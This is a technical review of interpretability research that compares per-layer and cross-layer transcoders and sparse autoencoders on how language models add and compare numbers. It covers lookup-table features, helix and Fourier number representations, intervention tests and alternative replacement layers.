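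Finding the components that do the arithmetic is much easier, and does not require knowing which variables they use. In another part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues scored circuits made of attention heads and MLPs by how far their behaviour differed from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. A perfect match scores 0. For arithmetic in Llama, the best methods scored 0.00 and random circuits scored 0.75.

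One could use the same swapping test on the variables found in Haiku with the CLT. If a model represents the last digit separately from the approximate size, replacing only the last-digit features of 36+59=95 with those of 21+12=33 should change the answer from 95 to 93. Running this test with SAE, PLT and CLT features on the same sums would compare the dictionaries on variables that the model is more likely to have.

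### Per-layer transcoders on subtraction and addition

Hanna and Ameisen used PLTs to study a small subtraction task in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the next word should be "is", because only one dog remains. The model has to work out 5−4 as an intermediate step before it writes the answer.

The PLT circuits contained features for the answer at the token where the model chooses between "is" and "are". These features were more common when the answer was between 1 and 3, and they appeared even in models that often chose the wrong verb. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could often calculate the answer but still wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", so calculating a number and using it to choose a verb are separate abilities. Only the largest of the five models did both reliably.

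For this kind of task, a CLT that skipped steps could connect the two operands directly to "is" and leave out the feature for "1". Training a CLT on the same model would show whether that happens. The PLT circuits do not show how the model subtracts, because Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search accepts any feature that is active at that token and either promotes the answer or often fires on texts containing it. Both a lookup-table feature for "5 minus 4" and a general feature for "the result is 1" could pass this test.

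Shabalin and Piotrowski compared PLT features and neurons more directly, using addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's accuracy was 30.6% after they removed 87 transcoder features in layer 18, and 23.6% after they removed the addition neurons. The neurons thus account for at least as much of the behaviour as the features do, and a researcher could find them without training a dictionary.

### Comparing two numbers

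Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied how six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Each model answered at least 98% of them correctly. The researchers analyzed attention heads and MLP neurons directly, without sparse autoencoders or transcoders.

In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping the two numbers and patching one component at a time pointed to two attention heads in layer 24. The outputs of these heads separate true comparisons from false ones, while the two main directions of variation in the input to that layer do not. Adding or subtracting the relevant direction often changed the model's answer. Both heads receive information from a head in layer 20. One mainly drives a neuron in layer 30 that promotes "Yes", and the other mainly drives a neuron in layer 31 that promotes "No". The other Qwen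 models have similar circuits, but in Llama and Gemma the relevant information appears earlier and is spread over more components.

A comparison like this does not need a lookup step, because one threshold is enough to decide whether $x - y$ is above zero. This remains true if each digit is a separate token, as in Qwen. For the four-digit numbers $abcd$ and $efgh$, a feature can compute

$$\text{ReLU}\big(1000(a-e) + 100(b-f) + 10(c-g) + (d-h)\big)$$

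once attention has brought all eight digits to one place. A PLT and a CLT could both represent this in a single step, so a short graph would not suggest that the CLT had left anything out.

The greater difficulty for both kinds of transcoder is that the heads in layer 24 may make the comparison themselves, through what they attend to. An attribution graph would then leave out the comparison, because it freezes attention. Alternatively, MLPs at the second number's tokens might compare it with the first, and the heads would only move the result. A PLT or CLT graph should then contain features at those tokens that fire when the first number is larger, which would be a reason to repeat the study with transcoders.

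## What happens when features are changed

Researchers test an attribution graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer respond as predicted. Although the features come from the transcoder, the response comes from the original model, so a replacement model that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that do not appear, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so the strength of this test depends on how researchers make the change.

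### Suppressing a feature that writes to several layers

In the hypothetical model from the ones-digit example, layer 2 writes "ends in 5" and layers 3 and 4 repeat it. Suppose each layer writes one unit, and layers 3 and 4 write only if they receive layer 2's signal. A single CLT feature represents all three writes.

Removing this feature by subtracting one unit from each layer's output as the model runs subtracts too much. Layers 3 and 4 repeat the unit from layer 2, so they write 0 once it is gone. Subtracting another unit from each brings the total to −2 instead of 0. Ameisen and colleagues call this double counting, and it can grow quickly when a feature writes to many layers.

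Their solution, *constrained patching*, is the method they used on 36+59. It changes MLP outputs recorded in a normal run and keeps them fixed, so the three writes here become 0, 0 and 0. Layers after the last patched one respond as usual, so the choice of that layer can change the result, as the amount of "ends in 5" left in the example shows:

| Last patched layer | If layers 3 and 4 repeat layer 2 | If layers 2 to 4 work in parallel |
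|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the layers work in parallel, a short range removes only part of the feature. A long range removes more of it, but the outputs within that range are fixed and can't respond to the change. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group". The features for "Analytics" act mainly through other features in layer 13 and beyond, so suppressing them should have less effect once the patched range extends past that layer.

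In their acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues tried several choices for the last layer and kept the one with the largest effect on the answer. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a feature matters at all, but it makes a positive result more likely than choosing the layer in advance would.

An alternative, *iterative patching*, recalculates the features inside the patched range after each change. This includes knock-on effects within that range, but they come from the replacement model, which is the model being tested. Repeated encoding and decoding also adds errors. Lange and colleagues often found CLT features harder to steer than PLT features, although they had hoped CLT features would be easier because each appears only once.

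### Why direct edges pass automatically

Suppressing "_6" on 36+59 was almost certain to weaken "_6 + _9", because constrained patching changes the same vectors that determine the weight of a direct edge. In the earlier example of an edge with weight 2, reversing the sign of the source feature changes its contribution from 2 to −2, so the target's input falls by 4 if the patched range ends just before the target.

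The knock-on effect on "sum = _5" is a real test because that feature weakens through "_6 + _9" only if the model's own MLP layers now produce less of the input to "sum = _5".

The test is therefore easier to pass for a CLT that skips steps, because it has fewer knock-on effects to predict. In the collapsed version of 6+9, the lookup-table feature writes "ends in 5" to three later layers and has a direct edge to the output. Suppressing it in all four layers removes those writes, so the answer changes as predicted. The experiment would confirm this graph even if the real model computes "ends in 5" in a separate step that the graph leaves out.

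Interventions are a harder test for edges between SAE features, because the original MLPs lie between those features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares edge weights with the effects of 36,000 interventions in conversations of two to six turns. Each intervention added a small fixed vector along a feature's decoder direction, and its effect was the change in a later feature's input. The weights and effects agreed substantially, but less well in longer conversations. However, the edges are based on gradients, which predict small changes best, so switching a feature off completely could give a different result if neurons cross their thresholds.

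### How well graphs predict the effects

For each of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graph, one at a time. A feature's influence along all paths predicted the change in the model's output better than its direct edges did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

The Spearman (rank) correlation between each feature's influence on later features and the measured change in those features was 0.72. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the patched range ran from the feature's own layer to two layers later, so the change in any target up to three layers away came directly from the weights. The comparison also ignored signs, so it did not test whether a feature that should excite another does so.

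*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar test with per-layer transcoders on FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator, with fidelity comparable to the CLT result. Pairs of features with similar predicted influence could still differ tenfold or more in actual effect. Graphs seem more useful for identifying which connections matter than for predicting how much.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes in later layers. They changed upstream features, added feature encoder vectors or added random vectors. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

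These two numbers are closely related. If the error is relative to the squared length of the real change, a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has an error of at least

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

even when its length is ideal. An error of 0.4 is only slightly higher, so after one layer the replacement model gets the size of the change about right, and most of the error is in its direction.

Over more layers, the direction becomes gradually less accurate and the size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the errors in size. The original model rescales a larger residual stream more strongly, but the local replacement model leaves this effect out.

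PLTs and CLTs gave broadly similar cosine similarities. The PLTs' normalised error was lower after one layer, but in the largest PLTs it built up slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may benefit from shorter paths through the replacement model.

PLTs' lower error after one layer is expected if CLTs skip some steps, because a CLT feature that has already fired can't respond to a later change. The similar directions suggest that this doesn't make CLTs much worse overall. But both measures are averages over many kinds of features, so a CLT could skip a step when adding numbers without noticeably affecting them.

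### What the error terms do

Error nodes are one likely source of these discrepancies. Hanna and Ameisen note that the errors added to a local replacement model are specific to its prompt. When a researcher changes a feature, those errors stay at their old values, but the part of the original model they stand for may change. If the dictionary has no feature for a carry and the error on 36+59 contains that signal, suppressing "_6" could remove the carry from the original model but would leave it in the local replacement model.

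In their review of the SAE circuits by Marks and colleagues, Shi and colleagues report that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. They also report that the circuits small enough for researchers to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning the circuits recovered 21% of the difference between the model's normal performance and its performance with every node set to its average.

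The contents of these errors are less clear. In a preliminary follow-up on Gemma 2 2B, removing the errors again destroyed performance on subject-verb agreement, but restoring a small group of SAE features in the middle and later layers recovered it. The errors may have contained partly computed versions of those features, with the computation spread across several layers. If so, an SAE for one layer could miss them, and a cross-layer dictionary might capture them better.

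*Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a model's weights, kept the CLT unchanged, and found that the CLT's errors grew. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06, while scores on prompts about unedited facts hardly changed. *Circuit-Diff* interprets the difference between the two drops as error nodes absorbing what the CLT can no longer represent. Errors also compound along paths, but this probably explains only part of the difference. If the share of influence kept at each step fell from 0.90 to 0.84, the share kept over a three-step path would fall by only about 0.14.

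### Features that matter only together

The PLT experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 8B shows that testing features separately can be misleading. Shabalin and Piotrowski divided the 87 addition features in layer 18 into 63 that closely match neurons and 24 that do not.

| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 less neuron-like features | no noticeable change |
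| The 63 neuron-like features | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Only 10 of the 24 features were active on the addition prompts, which fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's view that they are artefacts of training. However, removing them along with the other 63 lowered accuracy by another 44.6 percentage points. They may write some of the same information as the neuron-like features, so that the model gets the right answer as long as enough of that information remains. A circuit without them would be incomplete, although this does not make them separate steps in the model.

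Redundancy could also help explain why Ameisen and colleagues often had to reverse features instead of switching them off. A stronger intervention can overcome the contributions of features that the graph missed, but it also pushes the model further from its normal behaviour.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds a stricter test into training. Its method divides a model's weights, rather than its activations, into small parts. For each input, the output must stay about the same when any combination of parts that the method considers unnecessary is removed, including combinations chosen to change the output the most. On a four-layer language model, this gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders did. A similar test for an addition circuit would remove many supposedly irrelevant features at once and check whether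 the sum is still correct.

### Blocking the handoff between lookup and sum

Suppressing the "_6 + _9" feature in Haiku can't show whether a later layer computes "ends in 5", because suppressing it may also remove what the feature itself writes to later layers. Lange and colleagues propose a test that instead blocks what the earlier layers pass on. For addition, the block should go between the layers with lookup-table features and those with sum features. PLTs are better for locating this point than a CLT, which may have moved the later computation into earlier features.

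Let $y^a$ be the output of the lookup layer's MLP at the "=" token on 36+59, and $\bar{y}^a$ its average over sums of similar size with every combination of last digits. Each later MLP $\ell$ then receives

$$\tilde{x}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} - (y^a - \bar{y}^a)$$

instead of its normal input $x^\ell$. Later attention heads receive the same correction, so they cannot pass the signal on. The residual stream that reaches the output still contains $y^a$, so the lookup layer keeps its direct effect on the answer. If several layers perform the lookup, the cut has to cover all of them. It uses the model's real MLP outputs and therefore doesn't depend on which dictionary is correct.

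The main measurement is how strongly the model still favours answers ending in 5. In a four-layer model where each relevant layer writes one unit of "ends in 5", a cut after layer 1 would give these results:

| How the model works | "Ends in 5" before | After | What one merged feature would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 looks up the pair, layer 2 derives the last digit, layers 3 and 4 repeat it | 3 | 0 | it skips a step |
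| Layer 1 derives the last digit, layers 2 to 4 repeat it | 4 | 1 | it merges copies but hides their dependence on layer 1 |
| All four layers derive the last digit in parallel | 4 | 4 | it describes the model accurately |

If the ones digit disappears while the answer stays in the nineties, later layers must have depended on the lookup result. In that case, a CLT feature that reads in layer 1 and writes "ends in 5" for those layers leaves out a step of the model's computation. If the digit remains at full strength, the layers probably work in parallel. Alternatively, later layers might recompute the lookup only when the usual signal is missing, but their outputs would then differ from those in a normal run.

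A weaker digit is harder to interpret, because it could mean that later layers amplify a finished result or that the lookup vector itself slightly favours answers ending in 5. Comparing 36+59 with 38+57 would help, because both give 95 from different last digits. If the lookup layer's outputs for the two sums are similar after subtracting the average effect of each operand's last digit, that would suggest the layer already represents "ends in 5". If they differ but the next layer's outputs match, the next layer has performed a new step.

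Making the same cut in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoder (PLT) replacement models would show which better predicts the real model's response. A CLT that skipped a step would predict no loss of the ones digit, but so would a CLT that only merges copies. A wrong prediction alone therefore does not prove that a CLT skipped a step.

The experiment also needs a control, since any large change might disturb the answer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares intervening on labelled CLT features with intervening on the same number of random features from the same layers. Here, the control could be an equally large cut that removes information unrelated to the last digit.

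*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes the closest existing experiment, though it tests the connection from the ones digit to the tens digit, not the one from lookup to sum. The paper intervenes on the neurons for the ones digit so that the new digit should produce a carry, then checks whether the tens digit also changes. For example, if the result should be 582 with the carry, an answer of 572 means that only the ones digit changed. The paper takes the results as further evidence that each digit position has a separate circuit.

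Some models may have no handoff to block. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B combines the operands largely in the MLP of layer 18. Before this MLP, swapping an operand's representation changed the answer predictably. After it, swapping the operand worked less well, and swapping the sum's representation began to work.

Llama's neurons can do this in one step because they are *gated*. Each multiplies two readings of its input $h$, after passing one through SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU:

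$$\text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

For operands $x$ and $y$, suppose the first reading is $x+y-4$ and the second is $6-x-y$. The neuron's value is about 0.73 when the sum is 5, zero when it is 4 or 6, and negative for every other whole-number sum. It is positive for 1+4 and 2+3 but not for 1+3 or 2+4. The parallelogram constraint rules out this pattern for an ordinary neuron or a transcoder feature.

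A transcoder for a gated layer might still need lookup-table features, because its features apply a threshold to a single reading. Those features would then describe a step in the transcoder that the model doesn't perform. CLTs and PLTs are both public for Gemma 2 2B, but it too has gated MLPs, so a researcher would first have to check whether the lookup and the sum occur in separate layers.

Some later layers of Llama respond to the ones digit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a neuron that does this in layer 21 of the instruction-tuned version. Cutting the connection between layers 18 and 21 would show whether that neuron depends on the sum from layer 18 or works from the operands in parallel.

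## Comparison with accounts of addition that use no dictionary

Several groups have studied addition in language models without training a dictionary. They worked directly with neurons, attention heads and the geometry of the residual stream, so no sparsity penalty shaped their results. They studied open models, not Claude 3.5 Haiku, so one can compare the general form of the calculation but not individual features.

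### Neurons as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the four basic operations in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. When they patched one component at a time with its value from a different problem, most MLPs but only a few attention heads affected the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a simple classifier trained on the last token's activations could recover the correct answer only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers looked for the calculation in the later MLPs.

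About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues drew an operand plot for each neuron and checked which answers its output promotes. One neuron fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. Others fire when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a *bag of heuristics*.

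They tested this by removing all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applies, and by less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so the model can often answer correctly without one of them. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the rules that apply to a problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

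These rules resemble the lookup-table and sum features of Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT), but Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules. Their method is poorly suited to finding an order because it measures what a neuron writes by its direct effect on the output. They did find neurons that depend on one operand and seem to write information for later layers. The bag of heuristics is therefore compatible with a separate step from lookup to sum, but does not confirm one.

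### Numbers as waves and circles

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add two numbers up to 260, after which it answered with 99.7% accuracy. They measured how much each attention and MLP layer's output raised or lowered the score of each possible answer, and split this pattern into waves. A wave with a period of 10 peaks at every tenth number, so it favours answers with a particular last digit, while a wave with a period of several hundred favours a broad range of numbers. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

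Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long or the short waves and measured accuracy again:

| Layers filtered | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but usually had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. Haiku also has one path that estimates the sum and another that finds its last digit.

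The two accounts place the calculation of the last digit in different parts of the model, though both could be right. Haiku's lookup-table features approximate MLP outputs, while the results in the table suggest that attention is responsible. But the filter only changes what a layer contributes directly to the answer. An MLP could calculate the last digit in a form that has no direct effect on the answer, and a later attention head could then pass it to the output.

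Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found five heads of this kind in GPT-J. They studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and proposed that the models represent a number $a$ as a combination of nine values:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad\text{with a sine and cosine for each } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

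The first value places the number on a line, and each pair places it on a circle, where positions repeat every $T$ numbers. A line combined with one circle is a helix, so the paper calls the full structure a generalised helix.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests the helix by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first operand, then replacing the activation at that operand's token with the helix for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.21. Inserting the model's real activation for the right operand raised it by 8.34, keeping only the nine main directions of variation raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of the information about an operand that GPT-J uses for addition.

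Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method of addition the *Clock* algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. So the sum appears as an intermediate result, like the sum features in Haiku. A CLT for GPT-J that went straight from lookups to answers would omit that result.

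GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. When it gave a wrong number, the number was usually off by exactly 10. These errors were no more likely on sums that need a carry, so forgotten carries don't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low. The numbers 85 and 95 fall at the same point on a circle with a period of 10, so the mistake may arise when the model reads the answer from the helix.

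### Adding 6 and 9 by rotation

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a small transformer trained on addition with wraparound learns to rotate points on a circle. For last digits, if 0 to 9 are placed around a circle at intervals of 36°, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5.

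A model stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to combine them with the angle addition formulas:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y = (-0.81)(0.81) - (-0.59)(-0.59) = -1$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y = (-0.59)(0.81) + (-0.81)(-0.59) = 0$$

The point $(-1, 0)$ is at 180°, so the answer is 5. Each operand and the result take up just two dimensions.

The right digit, 5, matches this point with a score of 1, but the nearest wrong digits, 4 and 6, score 0.81, so a little noise could change the answer. Adding the circles for periods 5 and 2 raises the score of 5 to 3, while no other digit scores more than 0.5. This wider gap is one reason for a model to use several periods.

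The formulas require multiplication, which an ordinary neuron cannot do directly. A handful of neurons can get the same direction by another route, similar to one that researchers have found in one-layer models. Take five neurons with preferred angles $\varphi$ of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and activations

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(x-\varphi) + \cos(y-\varphi)\big)$$

Each writes a vector at twice its preferred angle. On 6+9, only the last two are active, with values of 0.69 and 1.12. Their vectors point to 72° and 216°, and the sum of the two vectors points to exactly 180°.

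| | Five rotation neurons | Full lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 | 100 |
| Digit pairs on which each unit fires | 41 | 1 |
| Active units per sum, on average | 2.05 | 1 |
| Pairs with the right direction | 90 | 100 |

The neurons write nothing for the ten pairs whose digits differ by 5, because these digits are on opposite sides of the circle and cancel out. A second circle with a different period can cover these pairs. None of the five neurons identifies a last digit by itself, so the parallelogram constraint still holds, but a feature in the next layer can read the digit from their combined output.

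Whether large models use this scheme is uncertain. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation in GPT-J, and the helix of the sum explained less of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's, possibly because Llama's MLPs are gated. There is therefore better evidence for how these models store numbers than for how they add them.

### Later tests of the geometric account

Feucht and colleagues have since found the closest link between neurons and circles, in Llama 3.1 8B. They identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write to the part of the residual stream containing the sum. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

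Two of the neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even. Nikankin and colleagues would classify them as heuristics, and Zhou and colleagues would describe them as a wave with a period of 2. The accounts overlap here because a rule about a number's remainder can also be written as a rule about its position on a circle.

The model uses the same neurons to answer "six months after August". It first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. This procedure recovered the correct sum 63% of the time even when the model had named the wrong month.

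This calculation would be a good test for skipped steps, because the evidence for the intermediate 14 comes from the model itself. A faithful CLT graph should contain a feature or group of features for 14 between the inputs and "February", and so should one from a per-layer transcoder (PLT). Researchers could therefore compare the two on a multi-step calculation whose intermediate result is known.

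Other work supports the wave-like representation but limits what one can infer from it. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found it throughout the layers of six models from three families. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same periods in every system it examined, including older word embeddings and even a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. Fu, Zhou and colleagues also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger wave with a period of 10, but a linear classifier could read the last digit only from the transformer's embeddings.

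A wave with a period of 10 shows only that the average activation varies with a number's last digit. If activations for numbers with the same last digit are spread widely enough, the groups still overlap. Finding this wave in a dictionary's reconstruction would therefore not prove that the dictionary preserved a usable circle.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that the logarithm of a number's size explained 55–63% of the variation in similarity between a model's representations of different numbers, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits. This challenges the emphasis on digits, but the number of digits does not depend on the last digit's value, and a small part of a representation can still determine the answer.

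Longer sums may also work differently. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier research in which wrong answers to long additions tended to be off by one because noise pushed a carry signal past a digit boundary. Such a model would need a carry feature, although Haiku's circuit for 36+59 shows none.

### How sparsity turns a circle into a table

In their 2025 review of circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Their example is addition, where other methods find a helix but attribution graphs show lookup-table features. They say this happens because transcoders are trained to preserve information, not geometry. They add that each graph covers one prompt, while structures like the helix tend to emerge only when researchers compare many prompts.

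The five rotation neurons show why sparsity has this effect. They have the same form as ReLU transcoder features, so a transcoder could copy them exactly. It could also learn a lookup table in which each feature writes the layer's output for one pair of digits. Both would reconstruct the layer perfectly, but the copy has about two active features per sum and the table has at most one. The sparsity penalty is roughly $\lambda$ per active feature, so the table's penalty is about half the copy's. Each additional circle widens the gap because it adds active neurons to the copy, while the table still needs only one active feature.

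Moving from one solution to the other requires only a higher threshold. Consider the feature

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(x-216°) + \cos(y-324°) - 1.9\big)$$

The lookup-table feature for 6 + 9 reads the same two circles, but the cosines add up to 2 only when the first digit is 6 and the second is 9. If either digit is off by one, they add up to at most 1.81 and the feature stays off. A lookup-table feature is therefore compatible with numbers stored on circles. All 100 such features are evenly spaced readings of the same two circles, which the graph does not show.

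Some of this fragmentation also seems to belong to the model itself. Neurons have thresholds too, and many of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied respond to limited ranges. Some features that Ameisen and colleagues found, such as those for a specific number or for numbers that start with 51, also have no simple description as waves. A feature that fires only on 36 contains every frequency from 0 to 99 equally, so using waves makes its description more complicated.

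The PLT evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 63 neuron-like addition features in layer 18, which suggests that the transcoder kept much of the model's own structure. But Feucht and colleagues needed only 28 neurons to explain most of that layer's role in addition. If all 63 features correspond to those 28 neurons, the transcoder split each neuron into about two features on average. That would be much milder shattering than replacing five broad neurons with 100 narrow features.

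To test whether the lookup table is in the model or comes from the dictionary, one could count the digit pairs on which each important neuron and each matching feature fires. If each neuron fires on about 40 pairs and each feature on one or two, the table comes from the dictionary. If both fire on only a few, the table is already in the model.

### Whether the problem is specific to one architecture

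A study of counting suggests that sparse dictionaries do not split every curve into many small pieces. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, and it represents counts up to 150 on a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in the average activations along this curve.

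Gurnee and colleagues also trained a crosscoder, a cross-layer relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), with 10 million features. Only ten of them represented the character count. Each fires over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and neighbouring ranges overlap, so two or three features are active at a time. Their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. The ten features reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks.

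The curve also affects the model's output. Changing the count within the six dimensions changed where Haiku broke the line, and removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Some attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve to align with the other. The evidence for rotation is stronger here than for addition in GPT-J, where the rotation step is still a hypothesis.

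The dictionary helped Gurnee and colleagues find the curve. They had made little progress studying the model without the dictionary, and noticed the curve after an attribution graph showed several counting features active at once. They describe features and curves as two views of the same representation, but say that breaking it into features imposes a "complexity tax" on the explanation.

SAEs show the same pattern in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the study with 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters and found SAE features that rise and fall over a range of positions. Automatically generated labels often failed to describe these features' role in counting. Labels for number features would have the same problem, because a label based on separate examples does not show that several features lie along one curve.

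Counting involves one quantity at a time, while addition combines two. Ten features can cover a circle of last digits, but covering every combination of two circles takes 10 × 10 = 100. This affects the three architectures differently:

| | What it has to represent for the ones digit | Features in a clean version |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | two operands before the MLP and the result after it | 10 + 10 + 10 |
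| PLT | the step that combines the operands | 100 lookup-table features, plus sum features |
| CLT | the same step, possibly with later ones | 100 lookup-table features, with or without sum features |

An SAE also breaks each circle into pieces, but it avoids the 100 combinations because it leaves the addition to the original MLP. It may split features further than the table assumes. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on common tests while dividing one of the model's features into several.

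PLTs and CLTs both have features with a single threshold and a penalty on active features, so training encourages both to build lookup tables. A CLT can also hide geometry by combining the work of several layers. If GPT-J builds the helix of the sum gradually in MLPs 14 to 18, one lookup-table feature in layer 14 could write all five layers' contributions. A PLT would need features in each of those layers, so a researcher could at least see the sum develop.

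No known study compares how well the three types of dictionary preserve the geometry of numbers. One could reconstruct the activations for all 10,000 two-digit sums with each dictionary, insert the reconstructions into the model and check how much of the helix's effect remains. But a dictionary could preserve the effect and still produce a fragmented graph, because many separate features can together reproduce a smooth shape, as the ten counting features do. The comparison would therefore also need to count the features each dictionary uses to cover the same circle.

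### Replacement layers that can rotate

An alternative is to replace the MLP with units that can perform a rotation. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, call their version a MOLT. It imitates one MLP layer with the function

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\; U_tV_t\,x$$

The first factor determines whether transform $t$ is active, much like the encoder of a transcoder feature. But an active transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, while a transform multiplies the input by a matrix, so its output depends on the rest of the input.

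On the circle of last digits, one transform could switch on when the second operand ends in 9 and rotate the first operand by 324°:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 0.59\\ -0.59 & 0.81\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.81\\-0.59\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

This turns 6 into 5, and the same transform works for all the other first digits. Ten transforms cover all 100 pairs, with only one active per sum. The solution is as sparse as the lookup table and much smaller, but it still treats the second operand as ten separate cases.

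Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared MOLTs with transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the same sparsity and number of parameters, MOLTs had much lower reconstruction error. The smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, though the researchers acknowledge that poor tuning may have worsened the results of the largest transcoders.

On the 18-layer research model, MOLTs matched the real MLP's Jacobian more closely than transcoders did, and the transcoders' match worsened as their dictionaries grew. A transcoder with ten active features can respond to changes in at most ten directions, far fewer than a MOLT with ten active transforms can.

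Researchers who use MOLTs still need an SAE or similar dictionary to describe a layer's input and output, because a transform describes only how the layer changes its input. Graphs that combine features and transforms are harder to read, and some transforms have no clear role. In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform that added nothing to the explanation. The results are preliminary.

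*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) independently developed a similar design called the Mixture of Decoders. Its transforms can use the full width of the layer because they share parameters, while most MOLT transforms are limited to fewer dimensions. The Mixture of Decoders was more accurate than both ordinary and skip transcoders at the same sparsity. Both designs could reduce shattering, but because they imitate one MLP layer at a time, neither lets a feature write its result directly into later layers.
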